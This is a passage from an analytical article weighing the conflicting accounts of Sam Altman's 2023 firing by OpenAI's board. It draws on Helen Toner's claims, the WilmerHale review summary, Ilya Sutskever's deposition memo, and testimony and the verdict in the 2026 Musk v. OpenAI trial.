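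Toner's third example could be the most serious. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know how well these worked. She gave no dates or documents, and the commentator could say only that the claim "could be a big deal". Taylor and Summers replied that the WilmerHale review had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. This does not fully answer Toner, who had said that the board could not tell whether OpenAI's products were safe, not that they were unsafe.

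The last example concerned a paper Toner co-published in October 2023, which presented the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival AI company, more favorably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The New York Times had reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that he had left a misleading impression. The commentator noted that the unnamed sources could have been Toner and McCauley, and judged the evidence inconclusive. Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection, but didn't give his own version.

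According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, an unsigned article, McCauley later testified that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. If the article is right, the claim no longer depends only on Toner and anonymous sources. But Sutskever, also in later testimony, said he found Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and had at one point supported removing her, which he discussed with Altman. So some of the opposition to Toner was real, even if Altman misrepresented McCauley's view.

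Shortly before the podcast appeared, Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor and Summers rejected their account of events at OpenAI and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. That is fair evidence of how he treated the new board, but weak evidence of what he had told the board that fired him, because he had good reason to be forthcoming after the firing. He had just lost his job over a charge of not being candid, and a law firm was reviewing his conduct for much of that time.

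### What OpenAI published of the WilmerHale review

The new board answered its predecessors mainly with the WilmerHale review, of which OpenAI published only a short summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the 2023 board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the directors fired Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down. They ruled out, as causes, any worry about how safe or secure the products were, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told its investors, customers and partners. This agrees with what Toner had told the Journal and contradicts early press reports of a quarrel over speed.

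WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons, meaning that the directors had fired Altman because they thought he was "not consistently candid". OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether they were right to think so. According to the summary, WilmerHale believed that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The commentator who checked Toner's claims reads "mandate" in a legal sense, meaning that nothing Altman had done obliged the directors to fire him. On that reading, firing him could still have been reasonable.

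OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that, according to the review, the directors had "acted in good faith".

Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that OpenAI had not made the investigation report available to employees, the press or the public. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings to the committee that oversaw the inquiry, but no written report, so there may not have been one. Companies often keep internal investigations private, but this leaves outsiders relying on a summary from the same board that announced its full confidence in Altman. One person whom WilmerHale interviewed told The Washington Post that the firm had offered no way to share information confidentially, which may have made employees more guarded.

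### Sutskever's memo

Musk sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, but his lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty. As a result, people who had described the firing in interviews, or not at all, had to answer questions about it under oath.

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces parts of the sworn pretrial testimony Sutskever gave on 1 October 2025. He had told the three independent directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support them. He sent the three a 52-page memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He had been considering this for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until several directors left and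 most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then asked Sutskever what he had based his memo on. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had also written that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. His source was Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, denies that it fired Altman and says Altman had to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. Sutskever had named people in the memo whom the directors might want to interview. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to them himself, and he recalled no discussion of the directors interviewing them.

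He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". In the published parts of the transcript, he confirms that the memo gave his view at the time but does not say whether he still believes the accusation.

At the trial, Sutskever valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and in his deposition he said that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had nothing to gain financially from confirming that he had called Altman a liar, which makes that part of his testimony more credible. These financial ties may also have made it easier for him to agree with OpenAI's lawyer about the faults in the board's process.

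### The trial testimony

The jury watched video depositions of Toner, McCauley and Murati in May 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner as saying there was "no one single cause" for the firing. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives her fuller list of reasons: Altman's honesty and candor, his resistance to oversight, complaints from two of his senior managers, and "his manipulation of board processes". These match the reasons she gave on the podcast two years earlier, when she was not under oath.

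McCauley described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behavior and testified that the directors "had real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also spoke of a "toxic culture," saying the board had heard that others were copying his dishonesty.

Murati is the most useful witness on this question because, by her own testimony, she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him and had feared that the company would fall apart. Yet she too said that he told different people opposite things, undermined her and set executives against each other. When a lawyer asked whether he had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she replied, "Not always."

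According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati also testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This is the closest the public record comes to supporting Toner's claim about safety information, although Altman was speaking to an executive and not to the directors. Sutskever's memo seems to describe the same incident. It refers to the model GPT-4 Turbo and the opinion of Jason Kwon, the executive who had argued with the directors on the day of the firing. Sutskever heard about the incident from Murati and never asked Kwon, so the memo and her testimony both rely on her account. Toner's and McCauley's accounts are more independent, since they also testified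 about their own dealings with Altman.

### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, and Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo objected that this did not answer the question, Altman said, "I do not think so," DW reported.

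Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Altman avoided the board's charge in his interview with Noah but had to deny it under oath in court. The press reports of his testimony contain only general denials. None quotes him explaining what he told the directors about McCauley and Toner, or what he told Murati about the legal team.

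### The verdict

The jury did not have to choose between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) says the time limit was three years and the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* says the verdict was advisory and the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict that day and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

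The verdict did not settle any questions about the firing. Even a ruling on the merits might not have, because Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Whether Altman had been candid with his directors was relevant only to how much jurors should believe him.

### Five points of comparison

**Whether Altman had any warning (agreed).** Altman and the directors agree that he had no warning he would be fired. Sutskever testified that they didn't tell Altman about their discussions because "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave much the same reason in 2024. But Altman had probably heard complaints from at least one senior executive, since Sutskever's memo has a section on "subtle retaliation" for feedback that Murati had given him.

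Both sides now attribute the firing to a loss of trust, but Altman blames miscommunication and the directors blame his dishonesty. The sworn evidence favors the directors' account, because three of them and an executive who opposed the firing described his conduct in similar ways, and he has responded only in general terms. The evidence is stronger for an overall pattern of dishonesty than for any single lie, since most of the underlying documents are not public.

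OpenAI's lawyer also asked about Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks. They took place after the vote, so they are poor evidence of why the directors fired Altman.

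**Who first proposed his return (largely unaddressed by the directors).** Two directors called Altman on Saturday morning, but none of the trial reports cited here quotes Toner or McCauley on who raised the idea of his return. Sutskever's deposition suggests that OpenAI's executives did. He recalled that, at the meeting where Toner made her remark about the mission, they told the directors the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. The New York Times places that remark on Friday afternoon. If both are right, the directors were already under pressure to take him back when they called.

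**Whether he was passive at first (disputed).** Altman testified, much as he had told Noah, that at first he did not want to go back. He then decided he was "willing to run back into the burning building" if the old board left. McCauley testified that after the firing the directors heard from others that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The press account does not date the calls. They would not prove that Altman was already planning his return, since he could have made them out of anger. But if he made them on the first night, he was already encouraging staff to see the board as illegitimate, as well as trying to make sense of what had happened. The coverage of his testimony does not include a reply from him to this claim.

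**Whether the process was unfair (agreed in part).** Altman called the process "super unfair". WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. Toner argues that secrecy was necessary, not that it was fair to Altman. Her argument explains why the directors did not confront him, but it is a less convincing reason for not questioning the people named in the memo. Interviews would have risked a leak, but they could have given the board firsthand evidence to show staff who asked why he had gone.
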